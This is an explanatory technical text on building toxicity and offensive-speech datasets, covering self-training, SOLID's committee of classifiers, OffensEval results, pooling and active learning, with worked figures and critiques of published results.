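4. From the sensitive subreddits, they took 7 million posts that scored above 0.8 and 3 million that contained listed words. From the non-sensitive ones, they took 10 million posts that scored below 0.3 and contained no listed word.
5. They trained a final classifier on these 20 million posts.

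This approach leaves less room for drift than a loop does, because the second stage's labels come from the word list and a classifier trained on gold labels, not from the first stage's classifier. However, both stages use the same ranking of subreddits, so the second can't correct a mistake in the ranking.

Khatri and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,929 hand-labelled remarks from a chatbot competition, about a quarter of them sensitive. The fourth column below is calculated from the precision and recall.

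| Labeller or training data | Precision | Recall | F1 on sensitive remarks | F1 as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | 99.4% | 24.6% | 39 | not given |
| Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% | 58 | 74.0 |
| Reddit posts, first stage | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85 | 92.0 |
| Reddit posts, second stage | 90.1% | 92.0% | 91 | 95.5 |

Nearly all the remarks the blacklist flagged were sensitive, but it missed three quarters of the sensitive remarks. The published F1 scores rise from 74.0 to 92.0 and then 95.5, but they don't seem to be comparable, because the first matches a plain average over sensitive and non-sensitive remarks, while the other two match an average weighted by class size. On sensitive remarks alone, F1 rises even more, from 58 to 85 and then 91.

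So the improvement is real, at least for short remarks to a chatbot. But the final classifier flagged about 3% of the harmless remarks, so its precision would be only about 24% if 1% of remarks were toxic.

### "X is the capital of Y"

Khatri and colleagues list "X is the capital of Y" among the hard cases their approach detected. They removed the real names, but the sentence was presumably about a city whose status is disputed.

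This could be subtle detection, because a statement about a disputed capital takes a side and will offend some listeners even though every word in it is neutral. Khatri and colleagues point out that even human annotators find such cases difficult because of the cultural context.

The classifier could equally have learned to react to the topic. Their explanation is that the combination of the two names with "capital" had become associated with sensitive content. If people argue about that region mostly in subreddits full of swearing, the training labels would produce this association even if the classifier had learned nothing about the claim itself.

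One could find out by scoring other sentences with the same names, such as a question about the capital, a denial, or a remark about the weather there. If the classifier flagged all of them, it would be reacting to the topic. Khatri and colleagues don't report such a test. One of their examples suggests that topic matters, though a single sentence is weak evidence. Every classifier missed "You've done so well for someone with your education level", an insult with no contentious subject.

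A chatbot loses little by avoiding the topic of a disputed capital, but a platform that removed posts for the same reason would delete ordinary discussion of politics and geography. Selective collection can cause this kind of topic bias in other datasets too.

### Self-training on top of gold labels

A team that has a few thousand gold labels can use self-training to add to them. Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023) tested this on two datasets in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*. OLID has 13,240 training tweets labelled offensive or not, and ConvAbuse has 2,501 training conversations between people and chatbots, labelled abusive or not. The unlabelled pool was 365,456 random English tweets.

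The researchers trained a "teacher" classifier on the gold labels and used it to label the pool. They dropped every tweet labelled with a confidence below 0.8, then discarded tweets from the larger class until the two classes were equal. They trained a "student" of the same size as the teacher on the gold labels and pseudo-labels together, and it became the next teacher. They ran four rounds, including the first teacher.

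This improved F1, averaged over the two classes, by 0.2 to 1.5 points for all five language models on both datasets. Ten improvements out of ten are unlikely to be luck, but their cause isn't obvious. The pool contained only tweets, yet it helped about as much with chatbot conversations as with tweets. Some of the benefit may come from balanced classes or from more training.

Balancing the classes matters because pseudo-labels are not equally good for both. In *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection*, Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher on 200 gold labels, half of them hateful. The teacher was still biased towards "normal", and its confident "hateful" labels were fewer and less accurate. They compared two ways to choose pseudo-labels, taking either all those with confidence above 0.8 or the most confident 10% of each predicted class. The fixed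 threshold gave stable results as long as no more than half of the unlabelled pool was hateful. Above that share, F1 dropped, in some cases below that of a classifier trained on the 200 gold labels alone. A random sample of posts is never more than half hateful, but a pool from a hateful community might be. Ludwig and colleagues suggest the fixed threshold when the labelled and unlabelled posts come from the same domain, and the 10% rule otherwise.

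### Where augmentation failed to help

Leite and colleagues also tried *data augmentation*, adding altered copies of the training texts. In other areas, this improves self-training because the classifier learns to ignore small changes in wording. They altered each pseudo-labelled tweet by translating it into German and back, replacing 30% of its words with synonyms, or swapping 30% of its words with their neighbours. Each copy kept the original's label.

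Three augmentation methods, tested with five models on two datasets, gave 30 comparisons with plain self-training. Augmentation lowered the score in 20 of them, raised it in eight and made no difference in two. The changes were at most 0.7 points either way and often within the variation between runs, so augmentation was mostly wasted effort but did little harm.

One explanation is that toxicity often depends on a single word. Back-translation turned a sexist insult into the word "females", and in other tweets it turned a mild curse into a strong one, so the copies had the wrong label. When Leite and colleagues had the first teachers classify the original and altered tweets, the label changed for 23.8% of back-translated tweets and 23.5% of those with synonyms. However, it also changed for 23.3% of tweets in which words had only changed places, so lost keywords can't explain most of the changes.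 Many probably happened because the teachers were unstable.

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tried to solve the keyword problem for harmful requests to chatbots, a category that overlaps with toxicity. They asked small language models to replace the harmful phrases with alternatives that kept the same intent and to paraphrase the rest lightly. Their training methods use pseudo-labels continuously instead of in separate rounds. The classifier labels a text and learns to give the same label to the altered copy.

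With 200 gold labels and no pseudo-labels, F1 on requests from a second dataset, Aegis 2.0, was 0.64. It fell to between 0.55 and 0.57 with back-translated copies and rose to 0.67 with copies paraphrased by small language models. For chatbots' replies, however, back-translation did better than the language models with 200 gold labels, perhaps because the models paraphrased the longer texts poorly.

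### Tests with 20 to 700,000 gold labels

Self-training seems to help most when gold labels are very scarce. *U-GIFT* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) started with as few as two labelled comments. In each round, it ran the classifier 30 times on 1,000 unlabelled comments, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and kept the 500 comments with the most consistent predictions. With 20 gold labels, plain self-training raised accuracy by 3.25 points and this selection method raised it by 5.30.

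In *Multi-Stage Training for Abusive Comment Detection in Indic Languages*, Rastogi, Ramaneswaran and colleagues (2026) describe a contest entry that used about 700,000 hand-labelled comments rather than a small seed. They fed a model's predictions back in as an extra input over several rounds, but the score of their combined models barely changed. They estimated that 9 to 10% of the hand labels were wrong, which may have limited further progress.

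| Test | Gold labels | Measure | Without pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, plain self-training | 20 | Accuracy | 82.6 | 85.8 |
| Dinută and colleagues, best method | 200 | F1 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Dinută and colleagues, best method | 2,000 | F1 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| Leite and colleagues, ConvAbuse, mean of five models | 2,501 | F1 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| Leite and colleagues, OLID, mean of five models | 13,240 | F1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
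| Rastogi and colleagues | about 700,000 | Contest score | 89.95 | 89.96 |

The tasks and measures differ, so only the two rows from Dinută and colleagues are directly comparable. They show the same pattern, though. The best result with 2,000 gold labels was close to the 87.0 that the same model reached with all 77,000.

These gains are on test data from the same source as the training data. On OAIMod, a different set of requests, all six variants that Dinută and colleagues tried with 2,000 gold labels did worse than training on the gold labels alone, with F1 falling from 0.66 to between 0.58 and 0.63. The unlabelled requests came from the same dataset as the labelled ones, and the researchers suspect that a more varied pool would have helped.

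The gain also depends on how many of the unlabelled comments are toxic. With ten gold labels, Song and colleagues' method added 9.25 points of accuracy when a third of the unlabelled comments were toxic, and less as toxic comments became rarer. It still added 4.25 points when none were toxic. In that pool, every comment the classifier labelled toxic was a mistake, so the gain can't have come from finding new toxic examples. The test set had only 400 comments, half of them toxic, so these results are weak evidence of precision on ordinary traffic.

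In *HMS-BERT*, Feng, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of self-training for cyberbullying in English and Chinese, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.9 towards 0.85. Their full system sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal with an accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for a standard multilingual model. But it scored slightly lower than the standard model on the Matthews correlation (0.353 against 0.365), a measure that a classifier can't raise much by favouring the most common class.

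Some newer designs return to fixed labels to avoid drift. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), on implicit hate speech, uses one model to label all the unlabelled posts once. It then trains a chain of models on successive portions of the posts, using those first labels, and trains the final model only on posts whose label stays the same across the chain. This removes unstable labels but, as with labelling rules, does not remove mistakes that all the models share.

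## Labelling millions of posts with a committee of classifiers

When a single classifier labels the unlabelled posts, its mistakes end up in the dataset's labels. A team can instead train several different classifiers on the same seed and average their scores, hoping that each makes mistakes the others don't. *SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova et al., 2020) did this for nine million English tweets. Dozens of teams then used the dataset in a competition, so there is unusually good evidence about how useful such labels are.

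Rosenthal and colleagues call the method *democratic co-training*, after Zhou and Goldman's 2004 algorithm. In Rosenthal and colleagues' version, the classifiers train on the seed and score every unlabelled tweet once. They never train on the committee's labels, so errors can't compound from round to round as they do in self-training or in Gao and colleagues' pair of learners.

### The seed and its three levels

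The seed was OLID, the dataset that Leite and colleagues later used for self-training. Including its test set, it has 14,100 English tweets with gold labels. Its creators searched Twitter for keywords that often occur in offensive tweets, and about a third of what they collected is offensive. The labels have three levels:

- Level A separates offensive tweets (4,640) from the rest (9,460). "Offensive" covers insults, threats and any profanity, even if it is aimed at nobody.
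- Level B divides the offensive tweets into targeted (4,089) and untargeted (551).
- Level C divides the targeted tweets by target: an individual (2,507), a group (1,152), or something else, such as an organisation or event (430).

Under this scheme, "We are a country of morons" is offensive, targeted, and aimed at a group. The levels are useful because insults to groups are often hate speech, while insults to individuals are more often bullying. But each level covers only some of the posts in the level above, so the lower levels have few gold labels. For example, a classifier has only 551 examples of untargeted swearing to learn from.

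### Four unlike models

The simplest member of the committee, PMI (pointwise mutual information), relies on word counts. For a word *w* and a class *c*, it calculates:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log₂( *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) × *p*(*c*)) )

A word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with a class is positive if the word occurs in that class more often than chance would predict. If a third of all tweets are offensive, but 80% of the tweets with a certain word are, the word's PMI with "offensive" is log₂(0.8 / 0.333), or about 1.26. For each class, the model averages such scores over the words and word pairs in a tweet, then picks the class with the higher average.

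FastText, a small neural network, also uses fragments of words, which helps with misspellings. The LSTM processes words in order. BERT, which had already learned general English from a large body of text, takes the whole sentence into account.

The table gives each model's *macro-F1*, the plain average of F1 over the classes, on OLID's test tweets.

| Level | Always choosing the most common class | FastText | LSTM | PMI | BERT |
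|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.419 | 0.662 | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.816 |
| B | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.657 | 0.498 | 0.705 |
| C | 0.214 | 0.590 | 0.585 | 0.461 | 0.568 |

BERT was clearly the best model at Level A, but the committee's average weights all four models equally. A label model like Snorkel's would probably have given BERT more weight. At Level B, FastText did no better than labelling every tweet as targeted, but it still had a quarter of the weight.

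As with labelling rules, combining the models can't remove errors they all share. All four learned from OLID, so if OLID's keyword search missed some kind of abuse, none of them had examples of it.

### From four scores to one label

To avoid OLID's keyword bias in the new tweets, Rosenthal and colleagues searched for the twenty most common English words, such as "the", "of" and "and". They dropped very short tweets and tweets with links, which often make sense only with the linked page. This left more than 12 million tweets. The committee labelled nine million, and the researchers held back the rest for testing.

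One harmless tweet reads "His kissing days are over, he's a pelican now!" The models' confidence that it was offensive was 0.659 for BERT, 0.568 for FastText, 0.523 for PMI and 0.304 for the LSTM. The mean and standard deviation are:

mean = (0.659 + 0.568 + 0.523 + 0.304) / 4 = 0.514

standard deviation = √( (0.145² + 0.054² + 0.009² + 0.210²) / 4 ) ≈ 0.131

SOLID gives only these two numbers for each tweet, so that users don't tailor a new classifier to any one member of the committee. It contains no hard labels for Level A. *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) points out that users must therefore choose the cut-off between the classes themselves. At a cut-off of 0.5, the pelican tweet counts as offensive.

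For their own experiments, Rosenthal and colleagues treated tweets with a mean below 0.20 as harmless and those above 0.70 as offensive, and left out everything in between. This removed the pelican tweet but kept a tweet with a strong swear word (0.809) as offensive and one about being in love with Winona Ryder (0.102) as harmless.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the committee labels about 1.45 million tweets offensive, or 16% of the dataset. That is probably too many, because the committee learned from a seed in which one tweet in three was offensive. Rosenthal and colleagues put the share of offensive tweets in a random sample below 3%. If that figure held under OLID's definition, at most 19% of the "offensive" labels could be right. But the share of offensive tweets is probably higher under OLID's definition, which counts all profanity. A Turkish dataset with the same definition and near-random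 sampling is about 19% offensive.

### Gains where gold labels were scarce

Rosenthal and colleagues trained BERT and FastText with and without SOLID and tested them on OLID's test tweets. The figures are macro-F1.

| Level | BERT, OLID only | BERT, OLID and SOLID | FastText, OLID only | FastText, OLID and SOLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.816 | 0.809 | 0.662 | 0.720 |
| B | 0.687 | 0.729 | 0.470 | 0.591 |
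| C | 0.589 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.515 |

At Level A, which had thousands of gold labels for each class, SOLID helped the weaker model but slightly hurt the stronger one, BERT. BERT improved only at the lower levels. This fits the pattern in self-training, where pseudo-labels help most when there are few gold labels.

The sizes of the gains are uncertain. OLID's test set contains only 27 untargeted tweets at Level B and 35 tweets in the "other" class at Level C, so a few tweets can change the score noticeably. On a larger test set, made from the held-back tweets, BERT's gain grew to 10.7 points at Level B but shrank to 1.8 at Level C, while FastText's loss at Level C became a gain of 11.7 points. The Level B comparison also slightly overstates SOLID's benefit, because the committee's BERT, trained on OLID with different settings, scored 0.705 rather than 0.687.

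To save computation, Rosenthal and colleagues trained BERT on only 20,000 SOLID tweets at Levels A and B, about 0.2% of the nine million, and they report that adding more didn't help. A plausible reason is that the labels all derive from the same small seed, so a few thousand confident examples may have been enough for BERT to learn most of what could be learned from the committee's labels.

The order of the training data also mattered. At Level A, BERT did better when trained for one pass on the SOLID tweets and then two on OLID than when SOLID came last. At Levels B and C, SOLID helped only when it came after OLID.

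Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the data a model sees last has the most influence on the final model. At Level A, the model learns a rough version of the task from the noisy tweets, and the plentiful gold labels then correct it. The lower levels have so few gold labels that a model trained on them last overfits to them, so ending with a large noisy set does less harm. They offer this as a conjecture, and they also changed other settings between levels, but any team can easily test it on its own data.

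### A test set the committee helped to choose

For the larger test set, the researchers sorted held-back tweets by the committee's confidence. "Easy" offensive tweets had scores of at least 0.8 from both BERT and the LSTM, with PMI and FastText agreeing. The threshold for "hard" ones was only 0.5. Five of the researchers first labelled the same 48 tweets by hand and agreed almost perfectly at Level A. The team then labelled tweets by hand, mostly with one person per tweet.

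| Committee's label | Tweets | Labels that people overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, easy | 2,380 | 193 (8%) |
| Offensive, hard | 835 | 165 (20%) |
| Harmless, hard | 278 | 145 (52%) |
| Harmless, easy | 2,500 | not checked |

The paper's text gives 25% for the second row, but 165 out of 835 is 20%. The 25% seems to come from dividing the 165 wrong labels by the 670 right ones.

In the third row, the committee was right less than half the time. It labelled the tweet "Somebody come get her she's dancing like a stripper" as harmless, while the annotator labelled it as an insult to an individual. Rosenthal and colleagues don't explain how they picked these 278 tweets, so the rate may not hold for the whole dataset, but weak "harmless" labels are clearly unsafe to rely on.

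Nobody labelled the 2,500 easy harmless tweets in the test set. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) states that the organisers added them "without further annotation", although the published table lists them under gold labels with no errors. They make up 84% of the harmless tweets in the full test set. If the committee confidently labelled an insult without swear words as harmless, the test treats that label as correct.

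The test set also leaves out tweets on which the four models disagreed. Its sorting rules require all four to classify a tweet the same way (the published rule for easy harmless tweets allows the LSTM a score of up to 0.8, probably a misprint for 0.2), but they agreed on only 52% of tweets at Level A. The pelican tweet could not have entered the test set, because the LSTM disagreed with the other three. So even the "hard" tweets are easier than much of SOLID, and the error rates in the table don't cover labels on which the models disagreed.

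### Twenty-two curse words

Rosenthal and colleagues also tried a program that labels a tweet offensive if it contains any of 22 common curse words. On the easy tweets its F1 was 0.936, the same as FastText trained on OLID and not far below BERT's 0.983. On the hard tweets it scored 0.580, slightly above the 0.570 of BERT trained on both datasets. They conclude that BERT and FastText were probably both overfitting to curse words to some extent.

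The committee's confidence therefore depends heavily on whether a tweet contains a curse word. Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 removes about half of the tweets labelled "offensive". This eliminates many wrong labels, probably including those on tweets like "It sucks feeling so alone in a world full of people", which the committee labelled offensive with low confidence. But it also removes insults without curse words. The remaining tweets are more accurately labelled and more explicit, so a classifier trained on them learns mainly a task that a 22-word list already does well.

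The filter also leaves some abuse labelled "harmless". Requiring a mean score below 0.20 excludes abuse that the models gave intermediate scores, but abuse that they all scored low stays in the training data. Nobody checked these tweets, so it is unknown how often this happens.

A later use of SOLID gives some indirect evidence. In *fBERT*, Sarkar, Zampieri and colleagues (2021) continued BERT's general training on SOLID tweets whose committee scores were above a cut-off. The model learned to fill in hidden words, so the scores only determined which tweets it trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned it on three hand-labelled datasets.

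| SOLID tweets used | Number | HatEval | OLID | Hate, offensive or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 0 | 0.483 | 0.794 | 0.806 |
| Mean above 0.5 | 1,446,580 | 0.596 | 0.813 | 0.878 |
| Mean above 0.7 | 700,719 | 0.550 | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean above 0.8 | 348,038 | 0.554 | 0.801 | 0.865 |

The loosest cut-off gave the best macro-F1 on all three. The biggest difference was on HatEval, which covers hatred of women and immigrants. Strict filtering may throw away useful variety. However, the stricter cut-offs also left fewer tweets, and Sarkar and colleagues didn't compare sets of equal size, so the smaller amount of data alone may explain the drop.

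### What competition teams did with the scores

SOLID was the English training set for OffensEval 2020, a competition with the same three levels. According to Zampieri and colleagues, who organised it, 87 teams entered the English track and 58 of them used SOLID. Six more tried SOLID but found that it didn't help. The best macro-F1 at Level A rose from 0.829 the year before to 0.92, and the organisers took this as a sign that SOLID had made the models more accurate.

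A better explanation is that the test had become easier. Wiedemann, Yimam and Biemann (2020), who won Level A, did not use SOLID's labels. In *UHH-LT at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, they argued that such labels couldn't contain more useful information than the gold labels the committee had learned from. They used 436,123 SOLID tweets without labels to adapt a language model, RoBERTa, to the language of Twitter, then trained it on OLID. The adaptation added only 0.2 points on average over ten runs. A plain BERT trained on OLID alone scored 0.910 on the new test.

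Their argument is too strong as a general rule, since SOLID's labels did help FastText at Level A and BERT at Level B. But for a strong model at Level A they seem to have been right. Dai, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Kungfupanda at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, trained BERT on each dataset separately and compared macro-F1 on both tests:

| Training data | OLID test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| OLID | 0.820 | 0.909 |
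| SOLID | 0.728 | 0.906 |

Training on SOLID lowered scores by nine points on OLID's hand-labelled test, but by almost nothing on the 2020 test. Dai and colleagues counted every tweet with a mean score above 0.3 as offensive, and this low cut-off may explain some of the nine-point drop.

The make-up of the 2020 test explains why it hid the loss. At Level A it had 3,887 tweets: the 2,500 that nobody had checked, and 1,387 that the committee had flagged as offensive. Annotators confirmed 1,080 of the flagged tweets and overturned 307. A program that simply copied the committee would have found every offensive tweet and raised 307 false alarms:

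F1 on offensive tweets = 2 × 1,080 / (2 × 1,080 + 307) = 0.876

F1 on harmless tweets = 2 × 2,500 / (2 × 2,500 + 307) = 0.942

The average is 0.909, which would have placed it in the middle of the 81 ranked teams and about one point behind the winners.

Ravikiran, Muljibhai and colleagues (2020), in *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, trained BERT on SOLID. Their classifier missed no offensive tweets, raised 306 false alarms and scored 0.909. When they read the false alarms, they found that more than half were rhetorical remarks with words like "disgusting" or "ugly", and that 28% were other tweets with swear words or similar terms. The classifier had apparently learned the committee's mistakes as well as its correct labels.

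Dong and Choi (2020), in *XD at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, missed only three offensive tweets on the competition's test. Combining six models had raised their accuracy on OLID tweets from 84% to 91%, but on the competition's test the combination did no better than a single BERT. They suspect overfitting, which may be part of the reason, but a classifier could beat the committee on this test only by rejecting some of the 307 false alarms, so a better model had little room to show an improvement.

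Ravikiran and colleagues also tried to select the more reliable labels by their standard deviation. They kept the 2.4 million tweets between 0.1 and 0.2, added the tweets from Level B as more offensive examples, and balanced the two classes. The upper limit removes tweets on which the models disagreed, but the lower limit oddly removes those with the most agreement, though a random search on the previous year's data favoured it. BERT scored 0.910 with this selection and 0.912 with all nine million tweets. Training on the selection took much less computation, but this test can't show whether the labels it kept were better.

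The released scores were more useful at the lower levels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Galileo at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, won Levels B and C by training on *soft labels*, which are class probabilities from several models. If the models give a tweet a 60% chance of being targeted, the new classifier learns to predict 60% instead of a plain "targeted". Averaged over five runs, this raised the macro-F1 of their better model from 0.688 to 0.712 at Level B and from 0.677 to 0.689 at Level C. A second model improved by similar amounts. Soft labels narrow the data less than a confidence filter does, because they keep doubtful tweets in the training set without treating their labels as certain.

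### Sinhala and Marathi

A committee is attractive for languages with little labelled data, although its classifiers also have less data to train on. Ranasinghe, Anuradha and colleagues (2022) built SOLD, a set of 10,000 tweets in Sinhala, a language with over 17 million speakers in Sri Lanka. Three native speakers labelled each tweet, and 41% were judged offensive. The team then collected another 145,000 tweets using the same keywords as for SOLD, scored them with eleven models, and released the scores as SemiSOLD.

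To choose extra training examples, they scored tweets with the three best models and kept only those whose three scores had a small standard deviation. They labelled a tweet "offensive" if its mean score was above 0.5. They then added the selected tweets to SOLD's 7,500 training tweets and retrained ten models. The last two columns show the change in macro-F1, in points, for the strongest model (XLM-R, a multilingual language model that started at 0.83) and for an LSTM that started at 0.60.

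| Standard deviation limit | Tweets added | Models that improved | XLM-R | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,819 | 10 of 10 | +0.1 | +4.0 |
| 0.10 | 8,474 | 10 of 10 | +0.6 | +8.1 |
| 0.15 | 47,746 | 3 of 10 | −2.1 | +1.8 |

As with SOLID, the weak models gained most. The best setting used about 6% of SemiSOLD, which roughly doubled the training set. Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute the losses at the 0.15 setting to noisy labels. Quantity may also have contributed, since machine-labelled tweets outnumbered gold ones there by more than six to one.

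The 0.10 limit also worked best for finding the words that make a tweet offensive. To find them, the researchers removed words at random and observed how XLM-R's score changed. The model's F1 on offensive words rose from 0.45 to 0.48 with the 0.10 limit and fell to 0.42 with the 0.15 limit.

Standard deviation measures how closely the models agree, not how confident they are. If three models score a tweet 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, the standard deviation is only 0.02, so the tweet passes the strictest limit and counts as offensive even though every score is close to 0.5. Scores of 0.65, 0.95 and 0.99 have a standard deviation of 0.15 and fail the 0.10 limit, even though all three models classify the tweet as offensive. SOLID's filter on the mean would keep the second tweet and drop the first. A team could require both a mean far from 0.5 and a small standard deviation.

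*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Social Media Posts in Marathi* (2022) applies the approach on a smaller scale. Its dataset, SeMOLD, has 8,000 machine-labelled tweets and includes the labels from each of three language models, so users can see which model disagreed and decide how much weight to give each one.

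## Choosing which posts people should label

A committee trained on one seed has trouble with kinds of abuse that the seed lacks. Covering them requires new gold labels, but a team can collect only a limited number, so it has to choose which posts people will label.

A team with the budget to label 5,000 posts can label them in rounds of, say, 100 and use the results of each round to pick the next 100. If it picked all 5,000 at once, a bad choice would waste the whole budget. People label every post, so unlike in bootstrapping, a classifier's mistakes don't enter the dataset as labels, though they do affect which posts get into it.

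### Boosted sampling

The simplest approach is to label a random sample and add some posts that are likely to be toxic. Founta and colleagues call this boosted sampling. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and had 80,000 of them labelled. They chose 70,000 of these at random. The other 10,000 each contained an offensive word and had a strongly negative sentiment score (below −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1).

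In an equal mix of 10,000 random and 10,000 boosted tweets, almost half of the annotations were abusive or hateful. The 4% that Founta and colleagues give for random tweets appears to be a share of the whole mix. If so, about 8% of the random tweets and about 90% of the boosted ones were toxic, which fits the full dataset, where almost 20% of judgments were abusive or hateful. At those rates, the random part would contain roughly 5,600 toxic tweets and the boosted part 9,000, so the boosted part would supply about three fifths of the toxic examples from an eighth of the dataset. But every boosted tweet contains a listed word, so abuse without such words can only come from the random part.

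Before spending most of the budget, Founta and colleagues ran small exploratory rounds to adjust the filters and the labels. They began with 300 tweets and seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. They then collected 10 to 20 judgments on each of the 88 tweets that annotators had found inappropriate. Annotators often disagreed about which label fitted, and used "offensive" and "abusive" for largely the same tweets.

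The researchers merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into "abusive" and kept "hateful" separate. They dropped "cyberbullying" because annotators rarely chose it and because it is defined as repeated behaviour, which a single tweet can't show. With the four remaining labels, at least four of five annotators agreed on almost 70% of the 300 tweets. Some of that agreement comes from having fewer labels. On the full dataset, at least four of five agreed on 56% of tweets.

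### Pooling

Search-engine researchers face a similar problem. To test a search engine, they need to know which documents in a huge collection are relevant to a query, but nobody can read the whole collection. They therefore combine the top results of several search engines and have people judge only this *pool*.

Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. They trained five types of model on each of five older datasets and used the resulting 25 classifiers to score about 13.6 million random tweets. A tweet entered the pool if any classifier scored it above a threshold. The researchers then drew tweets from the pool at random until the budget ran out. When they had labelled only the highest-scored tweets, they had found less varied hate speech.

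They compared the result with a later, larger release of Founta and colleagues' dataset:

| Dataset | Tweets | Hateful | Relative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and boosted sampling | 91,951 | 4.96% | 10.4% |
| Pooling | 4,999 | 14.12% | 14.6% |

*Relative coverage* is the number of hateful tweets without a listed hate word divided by the number with one. The pooled dataset has about 85 hateful tweets without a listed word and 580 with one. Pooling found about 18 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 1,000 tweets labelled, compared with about five in the other dataset.

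Some of this difference may come from how the tweets were labelled, not how they were selected. Founta and colleagues' annotators could call a tweet "abusive" instead of "hateful". Rahman and colleagues' annotators had only two classes to choose from, and they agreed little more than expected by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Active learning

Pooling needs older datasets to train its classifiers, and many languages have none. *Active learning* needs only a small seed, because the classifier that chooses the posts learns from the new labels as they arrive:

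1. Train a classifier on the labelled seed.
2. Score the unlabelled posts.
3. Choose a batch of posts according to a rule.
4. Have people label the batch and add it to the training set.
5. Train again and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The most common rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which chooses the posts the classifier is least sure about. One measure of uncertainty is entropy. If *p* is the classifier's probability that a post is toxic, then:

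entropy = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Take five invented posts:

| Post | Probability of "toxic" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Threat containing a slur | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Quoted insult | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Sarcastic compliment | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Politely worded stereotype | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Remark about the weather | 0.02 | 0.14 |

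If the team could pay for only two labels, it would send annotators the sarcastic compliment and the quoted insult, because another label on an obvious threat would teach the classifier little. With only two classes, ranking posts by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by how close their scores are to 0.5.

*Certainty sampling* instead chooses the posts with the highest scores, which here are the threat and the quoted insult. This suits rare classes because it finds more toxic examples, and the classifier's false alarms still provide difficult harmless ones. Rahman and colleagues compared the two rules on their pooled tweets, starting from five hateful and five harmless ones. Certainty sampling did better, especially when the budget covered less than a fifth of the tweets. By labelling half of the pool with active learning, they found about 80% of the hateful tweets, compared with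 about 50% expected from random selection. All these tweets had passed the pooling threshold, so the test doesn't cover hate that the 25 classifiers missed.

### A few hundred labels instead of 20,000

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, measured how many labels active learning saves. They simulated it with datasets that people had already labelled, hiding each label until the post was selected. They made pools of 20,000 posts, of which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive, from Wikipedia comments and Founta and colleagues' tweets. Each simulation started with 20 posts found by keyword and revealed the labels of the 50 posts with the least certain predictions in each round, up to 2,000.

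The table gives macro-F1 for a small pretrained language model. The last column shows how many labels the model needed to reach 90% of the score it got from training on all 20,000.

| Pool | Abusive | All 20,000 labels | Best score with up to 2,000 | Labels needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 50% | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| Wikipedia | 5% | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
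| Tweets | 50% | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |
| Tweets | 10% | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
| Tweets | 5% | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |

At best, then, 170 labels were enough, which is less than 1% of the pool. On the pools with 5% abuse, active learning beat training on the whole pool. Kirk and colleagues found that the posts the model was uncertain about were disproportionately abusive, so the training set moved towards an equal split between the classes. A team that already had all 20,000 labels could probably get part of this gain by balancing the classes itself.

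Much of the saving came from the language model's pretraining. On the Wikipedia pools with less abuse, random selection needed only 100 to 150 more labels to reach the same 90% mark. That mark is also fairly low, at a macro-F1 of about 0.73 on the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse.

Kirk and colleagues point out that both datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, which may take a model fewer examples to learn than implicit abuse. They also note that uncertain posts may take people longer to label, so 170 of them could cost more to label than 170 random ones.

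### Active learning on OpenAI's traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used active learning on real traffic to train its moderation classifier. The current version of the classifier scored a large random sample of texts, and three parallel streams selected some of them for labelling. One stream selected texts at random, one selected texts that scored above a threshold, and one selected those with scores closest to 0.5.

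They also weighted each group of texts with the same metadata by the square root of its size, to keep the selection varied. A group of 10,000 texts would then get ten times as many places as a group of 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

Markov and colleagues tested the system against random selection in three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000. About 40% of the actively chosen texts broke at least one content rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. More than half the violations were sexual content. The table shows the categories closest to toxicity, with the number of examples that 6,000 labels would yield at each rate.

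| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Examples in 6,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 33 and 385 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 10 and 185 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 and 40 |

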